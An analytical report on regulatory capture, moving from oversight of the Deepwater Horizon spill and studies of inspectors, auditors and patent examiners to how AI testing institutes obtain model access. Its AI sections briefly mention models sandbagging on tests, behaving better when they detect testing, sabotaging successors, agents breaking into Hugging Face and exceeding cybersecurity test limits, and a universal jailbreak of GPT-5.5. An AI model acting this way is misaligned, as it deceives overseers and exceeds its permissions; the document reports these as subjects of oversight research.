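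The inspector broke the ethics rules by inspecting a prospective employer without a waiver, whatever he found. But finding no violations in four inspections is weak evidence of favouritism. If the 16 earlier violations came from 16 separate visits, he had found none on about two-thirds of his earlier visits, and four such visits in a row would happen by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The chance would be higher if some visits had produced several violations. His earlier record also shows that having worked for a company did not stop him from citing it.

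A source also told investigators that company staff filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to trace over in ink. The investigators checked 556 files and could not identify any fraudulent alterations, and federal prosecutors declined to take up the case.

The Safety Oversight Board, which questioned far more people, described the employees it interviewed as "a dedicated, enthusiastic cadre of professionals". Rusco told Congress that the vast majority of Interior's employees and managers were "talented, hardworking and scrupulous". These are impressions, and the Board was itself part of Interior, but they are much more consistent with a shortage of staff and training than with widespread corruption. They are also consistent with cultural capture, since a dedicated inspector can sincerely believe that an old friend runs a safe platform.

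### Relying on BP to stop the leak

The government could do little about the Deepwater Horizon blowout without the industry. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the National Commission's staff, describes the effort to close the well, relying partly on confidential interviews. BP drew up the plans and bought or hired the equipment, and government officials supervised the work from offices in BP's building in Houston.

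The MMS had at most five employees there. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. The MMS staff checked BP's procedures for hazards and rule violations, but did not propose alternatives or judge whether an operation was likely to work. The Commission's staff concluded that a shortage of people only partly explained this, because MMS employees regarded closer oversight as beyond both their ability and their job. One employee said that industry had ten times the agency's expertise.

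In early May BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak to collect the oil. The main danger was that gas from the well would combine with seawater to form hydrates, an icy slush, and block the dome. BP told Interior's leaders that the chance of success was "Medium/High". One of its executives later said that BP's engineers had put the chance at 50 per cent at best, and outside experts said the industry widely expected the dome to fail. Government officials did not examine BP's forecast or its plan for dealing with hydrates in any depth. The dome clogged before the crew could put it in place.

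The officials lacked a realistic idea of what would happen when BP tried the dome. Better-informed officials would probably have challenged the forecast, but they might have approved the dome anyway, because BP had nothing better ready and the attempt did not risk damaging the well.

Engineers from three national laboratories began to arrive at about this time, and on 12 May Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, brought in a team of scientific advisers. Only some of them had worked on oil and gas, so they spent much of the month learning about deepwater wells. BP gave them data only when they asked, so they had to know what to ask for. They also failed to pool their knowledge with the regulator's. The laboratory engineers worked 15 floors above the MMS staff, and one MMS employee never dealt with them in more than two months.

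At the end of May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. A BP executive later said it was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were escaping. The laboratory engineers who modelled the operation were skilled, but they used the government's official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. The government now puts the flow in early May at about 60,000. The top kill failed three times, and several government scientists later thought the high flow was the most likely reason.

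The relationship changed on the night of 28 May, when BP's engineers met privately to work out what had gone wrong. An MMS director and a Coast Guard admiral walked into one of the meetings and said they had a right to be there. The well's steel lining contained discs designed to burst under pressure, and BP favoured the explanation that the mud had escaped sideways through them. The laboratory engineers concluded from their own analysis that only a fraction of the mud could have gone that way. The government still found BP's theory plausible enough to set aside plans for capping the well, in case trapped oil broke out through the sea floor. BP shut the well on 15 July.

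From then on, government teams supervised BP much more closely, and by mid-June they had a formal process for demanding information and action. This suggests that a government can narrow a gap in expertise within weeks. But the effect of expertise is hard to separate from other factors, because the scientists had a cabinet secretary's backing, the public was furious, and BP's own efforts had failed. Getting into the meeting took authority rather than engineering knowledge, but without the laboratories, the officials there would have had only BP's analysis. The MMS also could not have called on national laboratories and a Nobel laureate for its routine permits.

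Relying on the company also works only if the company is capable. BP, one of the largest oil companies in the world, needed 87 days to stop the flow. Snow reports in *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill* that Commission staff warned that other companies drilling in deep water do not have BP's resources. If one of them had lost control of a well in 2010, the government would have had to find another oil company to depend on.

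## Studies that measure the effect of familiarity, pay and industry information

Investigators interviewed MMS inspectors in 2010, and most of those inspectors thought they would resist company pressure better if they worked in pairs. Economists can test a belief like this with inspection records if something other than the agency's judgement determined how many inspectors went where. Researchers have also used an experiment and job histories to measure how much auditors and officials adjust their decisions to suit whoever pays them now or may employ them later.

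### Inspectors in teams

An office may send more inspectors to platforms where it expects trouble, so a simple comparison of large and small teams would be misleading. In the Lake Jackson district in Texas, about 8 per cent of visits by one inspector and 15 per cent of visits by three were followed within a year by a spill, injury or other incident.

Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used the wind to get round this problem. Inspectors fly to platforms by helicopter, and the office draws up the day's list before it knows where they can fly. When strong wind prevents flights to one part of a district, the inspectors due to go there join colleagues going to the calmer part. This makes the teams larger for a reason unrelated to the platforms they visit. Lake Jackson suited this method because it covered a very wide area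 after October 2003, when the agency closed the neighbouring Corpus Christi office.

The economists examined 2,008 annual inspections of production platforms in the district between then and September 2010. They measured how unevenly the wind blew across the district at eight each morning, and compared sanctions on uneven days with sanctions on other days. On uneven days the inspectors visited platforms similar in age, size and record to those they usually visited, which suggests that the wind assigned the extra inspectors more or less at random.

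An inspector who finds a violation can issue a warning, order the company to stop using a piece of equipment (a component shut-in) or order it to stop all production on the platform (a facility shut-in). A facility shut-in can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. The average was about 3 facility shut-ins per 100 inspections, and each additional inspector led to about 25 more. But the margin of error runs from about 2 to 48, because even very uneven wind changed average team size only slightly. An ordinary comparison of teams, adjusted for differences between platforms and operators, gives an increase of about 3 per 100.

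These two estimates have different implications for how an agency should use its staff. Using the higher one, Muehlenbachs and colleagues calculate that an inspector who joins an existing team produces twelve times as many facility shut-ins as one who makes a separate visit alone, so they recommend fewer inspections by larger teams. With the lower estimate, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

The results give little support to the inspectors' belief in working in pairs. In the ordinary comparison, pairs did not issue clearly more of any kind of sanction than inspectors working alone. Teams of three did, with about 66 more component shut-ins and 12 more facility shut-ins per 100 inspections. But only 89 visits had three inspectors, and the office may have sent three to some platforms because it was worried about them.

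It is also unclear why larger teams are stricter. A company may find it harder to pressure three inspectors into leniency than one, as the inspectors expected. But a larger team also brings more knowledge and can check more, since one member can read the records while the others watch the crew test the safety devices. If better detection were the only reason, warnings might have been expected to rise too. In the ordinary comparison, they barely rose while severe sanctions clearly did, which gives the pressure explanation some support. However, the agency's checklist largely fixes the sanction for each violation, so a team that tested more equipment could have issued more shut-ins simply because it found more serious faults.

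In the study's estimates based on the wind, stricter inspections were followed by fewer incidents over the next six and twelve months, but incidents were too rare for the economists to rule out chance.

### Inspectors who know the platform

An inspector who has visited a platform many times knows its weak points and should find more violations, but he may also go easier on a crew he knows. Familiar inspectors should be stricter if leniency comes mainly from a lack of knowledge, and more lenient if it comes mainly from friendship.

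In *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) used the closure of the Corpus Christi office to test how familiarity affects enforcement. The closure merged two areas and sent inspectors to platforms they had seldom visited. The average number of visits an inspector had made to the same platform in the previous five years fell by 0.88 relative to the rest of the Gulf, from a starting level of about 1.4. The economists used 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006 to compare the change in sanctions in the merged area with the change elsewhere.

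Component shut-ins rose by 23 per 100 inspections relative to the other districts, against an overall average of 37. Warnings and facility shut-ins showed no clear change. If the loss of familiarity caused the rise, inspectors became stricter even though they knew less about the platforms they inspected. This would fit cultural capture much better than ignorance as an explanation.

Familiarity may not have been the cause, for several reasons. In the merged area the average number of component shut-ins rose from 38 to 46 per 100 inspections, while in the other districts it fell from 42 to 29. About three-fifths of the difference between these changes therefore comes from the fall elsewhere, which counts as an effect of the closure only if shut-ins in Texas would otherwise have fallen as much. The timing is also odd, because repeat visits dropped soon after 2003, but the year-by-year estimates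 show a statistically clear rise in component shut-ins only in 2009 and 2010.

Closing an office also changes more than familiarity. The platforms near Corpus Christi were moved to the Lake Jackson office, where inspectors in 2009 found violations on a much larger share of visits than inspectors in Louisiana did. Stricter managers or local habits at Lake Jackson could have produced the same result. The 2015 revision of the team study leaves the familiarity estimate out of its main results.

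Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite asked nursing home inspectors about their attitudes. Inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to rate a home as complying with the rules. The study measured this attitude directly instead of inferring it from past visits, but inspectors who happen to see well-run homes may come to think well of the industry, so the attitude may not have caused the favorable ratings.

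### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly audit. Private auditors visit each plant in three seasons and measure its air and water pollution. The plant usually chooses and pays its auditor. The regulator can decertify dishonest auditors and shut down plants that break the limits. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

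Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned about half to the new system. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

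Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29 per cent of cases. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would look plausible. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59 per cent actually did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

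Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Honest audits led to these cuts because the regulator had the legal power to act on them and was ready to use it. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

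Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. They had the same training and instruments under both systems, so their false reports under the old one did not come from a lack of skill.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the new system together, so the experiment cannot show which part made the difference. They think each one needed the others. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the fee rose by only 21,000, so the average auditor made no extra profit by being honest.

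Gujarat's auditors resemble the private bodies that Ball would like to certify AI developers more closely than they resemble the MMS's inspectors, whom the agency itself paid. Government institutes depend on the companies they assess in a weaker way. Developers do not pay the UK or US institute for a favourable report, but both institutes need developers to supply the next model, much as the auditors needed plants to hire them again. The experiment shows that such dependence can distort the reports of people who know how to do the work properly. But its numbers come from a market in which auditors could save money by not measuring at all, and salaried government staff lack that incentive.

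### Regulators who later join industry

The Lake Charles inspector who negotiated a job with a company while inspecting its platforms made only four such inspections, too few to show whether the offer affected him. The US Patent and Trademark Office has far better data. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

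Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications almost at random among the examiners in each technical field, so an examiner could not just pick a favourite firm's best work. The economists could also compare one examiner's decisions about different firms, so differences in general strictness or skill between examiners do not affect the comparison.

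Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, and 6.2 to 11 per cent more to other firms with the same postal code as their future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann reason that examiners rarely know which firm will have a vacancy but often know where they want to live, so they have reason to please every firm in the area. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

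Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other inventors than other patents did. Citations are a common, if rough, measure of a patent's quality, so this suggests that the firms did not attract both generous decisions and job applications simply by doing excellent work. To check whether generous decisions led to jobs, rather than the prospect of a job leading to generous decisions, the economists looked at where examiners had gone to university, which was settled before they made any decisions. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office were not.

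Tabakovic and Wollmann report, however, that studies of the same kind of career move among bank examiners, which compared states or periods, have tended to find no evidence of capture. They also describe a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues, which found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tended to hire its harsher lawyers. The hope of a private job may encourage officials to be strict, because winning tough cases shows the skill that defence firms want.

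These findings do not necessarily conflict with the patent study, because they measure how officials treat firms in general rather than how they treat future employers. Suppose an official deals with 100 firms of equal size and makes 15 per cent more favourable decisions for one of them, a future employer. The official's overall rate of favourable decisions rises by only 0.15 per cent, which a comparison between officials, states or years would almost certainly miss. The SEC study likewise measured how harsh lawyers were towards defendants in general.

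One person can be both skilled and biased. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe two studies of analysts at private credit-rating agencies, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Both found that analysts gave somewhat higher ratings to companies they later joined. One of the studies, by Elisabeth Kempf, also found that these analysts were more accurate overall. A regulator that banned such moves could therefore lose some of its best people. Tabakovic and Wollmann likewise say that restricting patent examiners' moves might discourage talented people from applying for the job, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

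### Separating knowledge from money

The studies differ in what they changed and what they held constant, and this determines what each can say about expertise.

| Study | What changed | What stayed largely the same | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlenbachs and colleagues, on teams | The number of inspectors, and so their combined time, knowledge and resistance to pressure | The platforms and the rules | 25 more facility shut-ins per 100 inspections for each added inspector, with a wide margin of error |
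| Muehlenbachs and colleagues, on familiarity | Inspectors' past contact with the platform, what they knew about it and the office in charge | The rules | 23 more component shut-ins per 100 inspections |
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor, the fee and the risk of a repeat measurement | The auditors' skills and the legal limits | About 80 per cent fewer false reports of compliance |
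| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Whether the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner | The examiner | 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents granted |

The Gujarat and patent studies separate the effect of money from the effect of knowledge most clearly, because they compare the same people under different incentives. They show that material interests can bias a competent person's decisions. Neither study varied anyone's expertise, so they do not show whether a lack of it does harm. In the Gulf studies, what inspectors knew did change, but other things changed at the same time.

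No study in the table reproduces the situation of the MMS official who let BP set its cement plug at 3,000 feet. He lacked the training to judge BP's explanation and, as far as anyone found, had no payment or job at stake. To measure how much such a lack of knowledge matters, a researcher would have to vary what officials know while keeping their incentives the same. In other cases, the Gujarat and patent studies give investigators a reason to look beyond an official's lack of knowledge. When an official who knows little makes lenient decisions, they should also ask who pays that official and who might hire them next, because a well-informed person in the same position might have been just as lenient.

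### What experts said about industry's influence on AI policy

Research on AI policy has so far relied more on opinions and documents than on experiments. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Most worked in US universities, research organisations or advocacy groups, and a few in Britain or the European Union. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

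Experts named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some questions and away from others, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Experts in ten interviews mentioned industry's influence over academic research, which often depends on companies for funding and computing power. Experts in nine mentioned information management, such as keeping quiet about how a company trained its model while publicising its helpful uses. Experts in seven mentioned the status of technical experts and chief executives, which Kwak treats as a form of cultural capture.

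These figures count the interviews in which a channel came up, so they do not measure how strong its influence was. The list may also have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed the possibility that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors.

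No expert suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes among bank regulators, and only one mentioned the flood of technical material that worries Wagner. But AI policy was very new at the time. AISI was about three months old, and neither the United States nor the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

The interviews also show why knowledge and industry influence are hard to separate. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else and can produce more figures. The staff member also thought that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Those experts may have prevented bad rules, or they may have brought industry's outlook with them. More expertise does not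 always lead to stricter decisions, so strictness alone is a poor measure of whether officials are well informed.

### Who brings evidence to US agencies

If companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, their public comments should contain a lot of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short ones, duplicates and files without usable text. They checked a language model's accuracy against about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand, then used it to find the sources each comment cited.

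In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as many. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses but over three times as many legal sources, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

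Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Wagner's argument is largely about volume, but the researchers compared comments of equal length and left out appended reports, which excluded much of the material that could overwhelm an agency. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model may tell officials something nobody else knows without citing anything.

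About 56 per cent of 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for more than half of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so self-citation was not limited to industry. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities. But the business figure is based on only 117 citations, and AI researchers of all kinds commonly release papers before review.

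None of this shows whether the comments changed any decision, since many of the proposals had not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Wagner expected the same fear of litigation to make agencies concede to commenters, but Love's figures suggest that agencies often respond to a comment without changing their plans.

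Neither Wei and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues studied the people who test AI models. Their results therefore cannot show whether a tester softens a finding because the developer knows more or because the institute might lose access to the next model. Researchers could adapt the Gujarat experiment by assigning testers to developers at random and having a second team repeat some of the tests. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two competent engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney. If a second team of AI testers found a dangerous ability that the first had missed, the first team might have been lenient, or the second might have found a better way to bring the ability out.

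## Case records of how the AI institutes get access to models

The evidence on whether relying on developers for access makes AI testers lenient consists of contracts, announcements and news reports. These describe what developers let testers see, for how long, and how much of it the public could read. Nobody has yet tested the question with an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

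The most limited form of access is the public interface, where a tester sends requests and reads answers as any customer does. This shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, and whether a cleverly worded request gets past its safeguards. But when the model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether the model was capable of doing it.

A version without safeguards can help testers find out whether a model is able to do harmful things, because it will attempt even harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing for cyberattack and biological risks used its models both with and without safeguards. If the unprotected version can plan an attack that the protected one refuses to plan, the public's safety depends on nobody breaking the safeguards.

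Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. Testers who can read the full reasoning may notice a model deliberately doing badly on a test, which OpenAI thinks might not be detectable any other way. But the written reasoning may not fully show how the model reached its answer.

Testers can learn more by examining a model's internal workings. They can check its activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, for signs that it recognises a test and is behaving better than it normally would. They can also retrain the model by changing its weights, the numbers set during training, to see what a criminal with a copy could make it do. OpenAI did this retraining itself for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and asked outside experts only to review its methods and results. It explained that few organisations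 outside the major developers had the necessary equipment and expertise. Most testers therefore could not have repeated the work even with full access.

Training records help testers find out why a model behaves as it does. They show what data the developer used and which behaviour it rewarded, so testers can check whether training encouraged the model to deceive people.

The deepest access covers models that a company uses only internally, often long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late to catch some of the worst risks, such as a model that sabotages its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The danger also depends on a company's procedures,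 such as whether it monitors every use of a model, so testers need to question the staff too.

These forms of access can come in different combinations. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies let it read the models' unedited reasoning.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. So even a highly skilled tester who reports that a model is safe is partly trusting the developer.

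### What the agreements promise

AISI tests models before release because developers have agreed to let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but warns that the arrangement relies on the developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI similarly promised the US institute early access to its next model as part of a collaboration to improve evaluation methods.

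Developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outsiders therefore often can't tell how early testers get access, which version they get, or what happens if they want to publish something the developer dislikes.

Companies rarely publish these terms, but in November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may use their results in research papers, but OpenAI must approve each publication in writing. The contracts treat everything a model produces before its public release as confidential, along with the tester's own work on it, so a tester who found a serious danger at that stage could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission. The contract terms are also confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy,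 and that payment never depends on the results. The government institutes may have negotiated better terms, since governments have more bargaining power than small testing firms.

The US government has also set up a voluntary testing scheme, which covers only models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House had finished it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it.

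The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process that the order outlines. National security agencies design a classified test of hacking ability, and any model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to that model for up to 30 days before they release it to their first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

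The Federation objects that no outsider has both the access and the expertise to catch the government's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres don't rely on developers for money. The secrecy does make it harder for a developer to train its model to do well on the tests. The NSA has its own hacking specialists, so it probably depends less on developers for knowledge than testers in other fields do. But it still depends on developers for the models, because they can decline to take part.

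### The pause in British access in autumn 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic was giving only US organisations and AISI access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In September Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of US organisations and not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

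Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the request was meant to ensure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment.

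The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went without new models for longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

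The episode is poor evidence that developers punish critical testers, because a government cut off the access. None of these accounts connects the request with anything AISI had found. In April Anthropic had given AISI a model that it was withholding from other organisations outside the United States, so it was evidently willing to share. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models. The change in US policy explains the loss of access better than a change in Anthropic's attitude to AISI would.

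The pause shows that AISI can lose access through no fault of its own. Its testers were as skilled as before, but their skill was no use without the models, and a minister had to lobby to restore access. AISI may now have a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the US government, as well as findings that annoy developers.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Outright refusals by developers are hard to document. Most complaints concern how much time testers had and which version they could test.

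METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR said it would expect higher scores if it put more effort into drawing out the models' abilities. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

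The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, surveyed developers about the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One answered more than three weeks, and another more than two weeks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' reports that developers had withheld details of their models and demanded results at very short notice.

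In April 2026, AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A lack of skill is an unlikely reason, since AISI's experts had taken only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, in an earlier version. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

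No developer in these cases clearly cut off a tester because of what the tester found. The cases do show that a developer can leave a gap in the evidence without refusing access, by allowing too little time or changing the model after the test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators much deeper access. These are outsiders who work inside a developer and can see much of what its employees see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access on 12 September, and the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

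On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), these sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

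Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, METR will set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

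The table compares who controls publication under four arrangements, as the companies and Apollo describe them.

| Arrangement | What evaluators may publish | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, published in 2025 | Non-commercial research | Written approval of every publication |
| Anthropic and evaluators it has worked with before | Whatever findings they choose | No approval of findings |
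| Anthropic and new firms | Reports that Anthropic has signed off | Review and sign-off while the firm learns how its models work |
| OpenAI and Apollo, from November 2026 | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | Requests to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic justifies reviewing new firms' reports by claiming greater expertise. A new firm may well misread what it sees, and a correction from Anthropic would then make the report more accurate. But new firms are also the least able to tell whether a correction is honest or self-serving.

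An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In the formal models, a firm that can prove its claims discloses even bad news, because a regulator assumes the worst if the firm stays silent. Apollo's right to report a refusal puts similar pressure on OpenAI, but the pressure is weaker because OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, so readers can't be sure that a refusal hides a danger.

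Developers also choose their evaluators. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire had turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a stronger reason to please the developer than a patent examiner who hopes for a job at a law firm.

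### Why developers limit access

Some of the developers' reasons concern security. On 4 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which recent models exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose, so a tester without secure facilities could cause the kind of harm it is trying to measure. But keeping models inside the companies may not make them safe. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

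Trade secrets are harder to protect without weakening the evaluation. According to Reuters, the companies worry that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Staff might speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague in the room. An evaluator limited to one company at a time would depend more on that company and could not compare its practices with a competitor's.

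A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic, for example, describes training information as commercially sensitive, but a tester would need some of it to find out whether training had rewarded deception.

Testing also takes time, and Kalkar and colleagues describe AI companies as racing each other to market. A developer with nothing to hide might give testers two weeks instead of ten because a competitor is about to release a similar model. A limit on access is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, even though testers learn less because of it.

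Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to protect secrets without letting developers suppress findings. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. If evaluators could not get the evidence they needed, they could report that as their finding, so a developer would gain less by withholding evidence. The proposal would work only if the oversight body had people who could understand the full report.

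### Does fear of losing access soften findings?

Testers who will need access to a developer's next model have a reason to go easy on the current one, much as Gujarat's auditors did with the plants that hired them. The public sees only the final wording, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative result.

Evaluators have published several critical reports and kept their access. METR complained publicly about how little time it had to evaluate o3, but it later evaluated GPT-5 and is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. AISI disclosed its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI was apparently still willing to share models with AISI in September, since the White House would otherwise have had little reason to ask OpenAI to stop. The British government did not become noticeably more cautious after the pause.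 On the day The Telegraph reported the reversal, Narayan was preparing a speech saying that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The speech is limited evidence of how AISI will report its findings, because ministers do not write its test reports.

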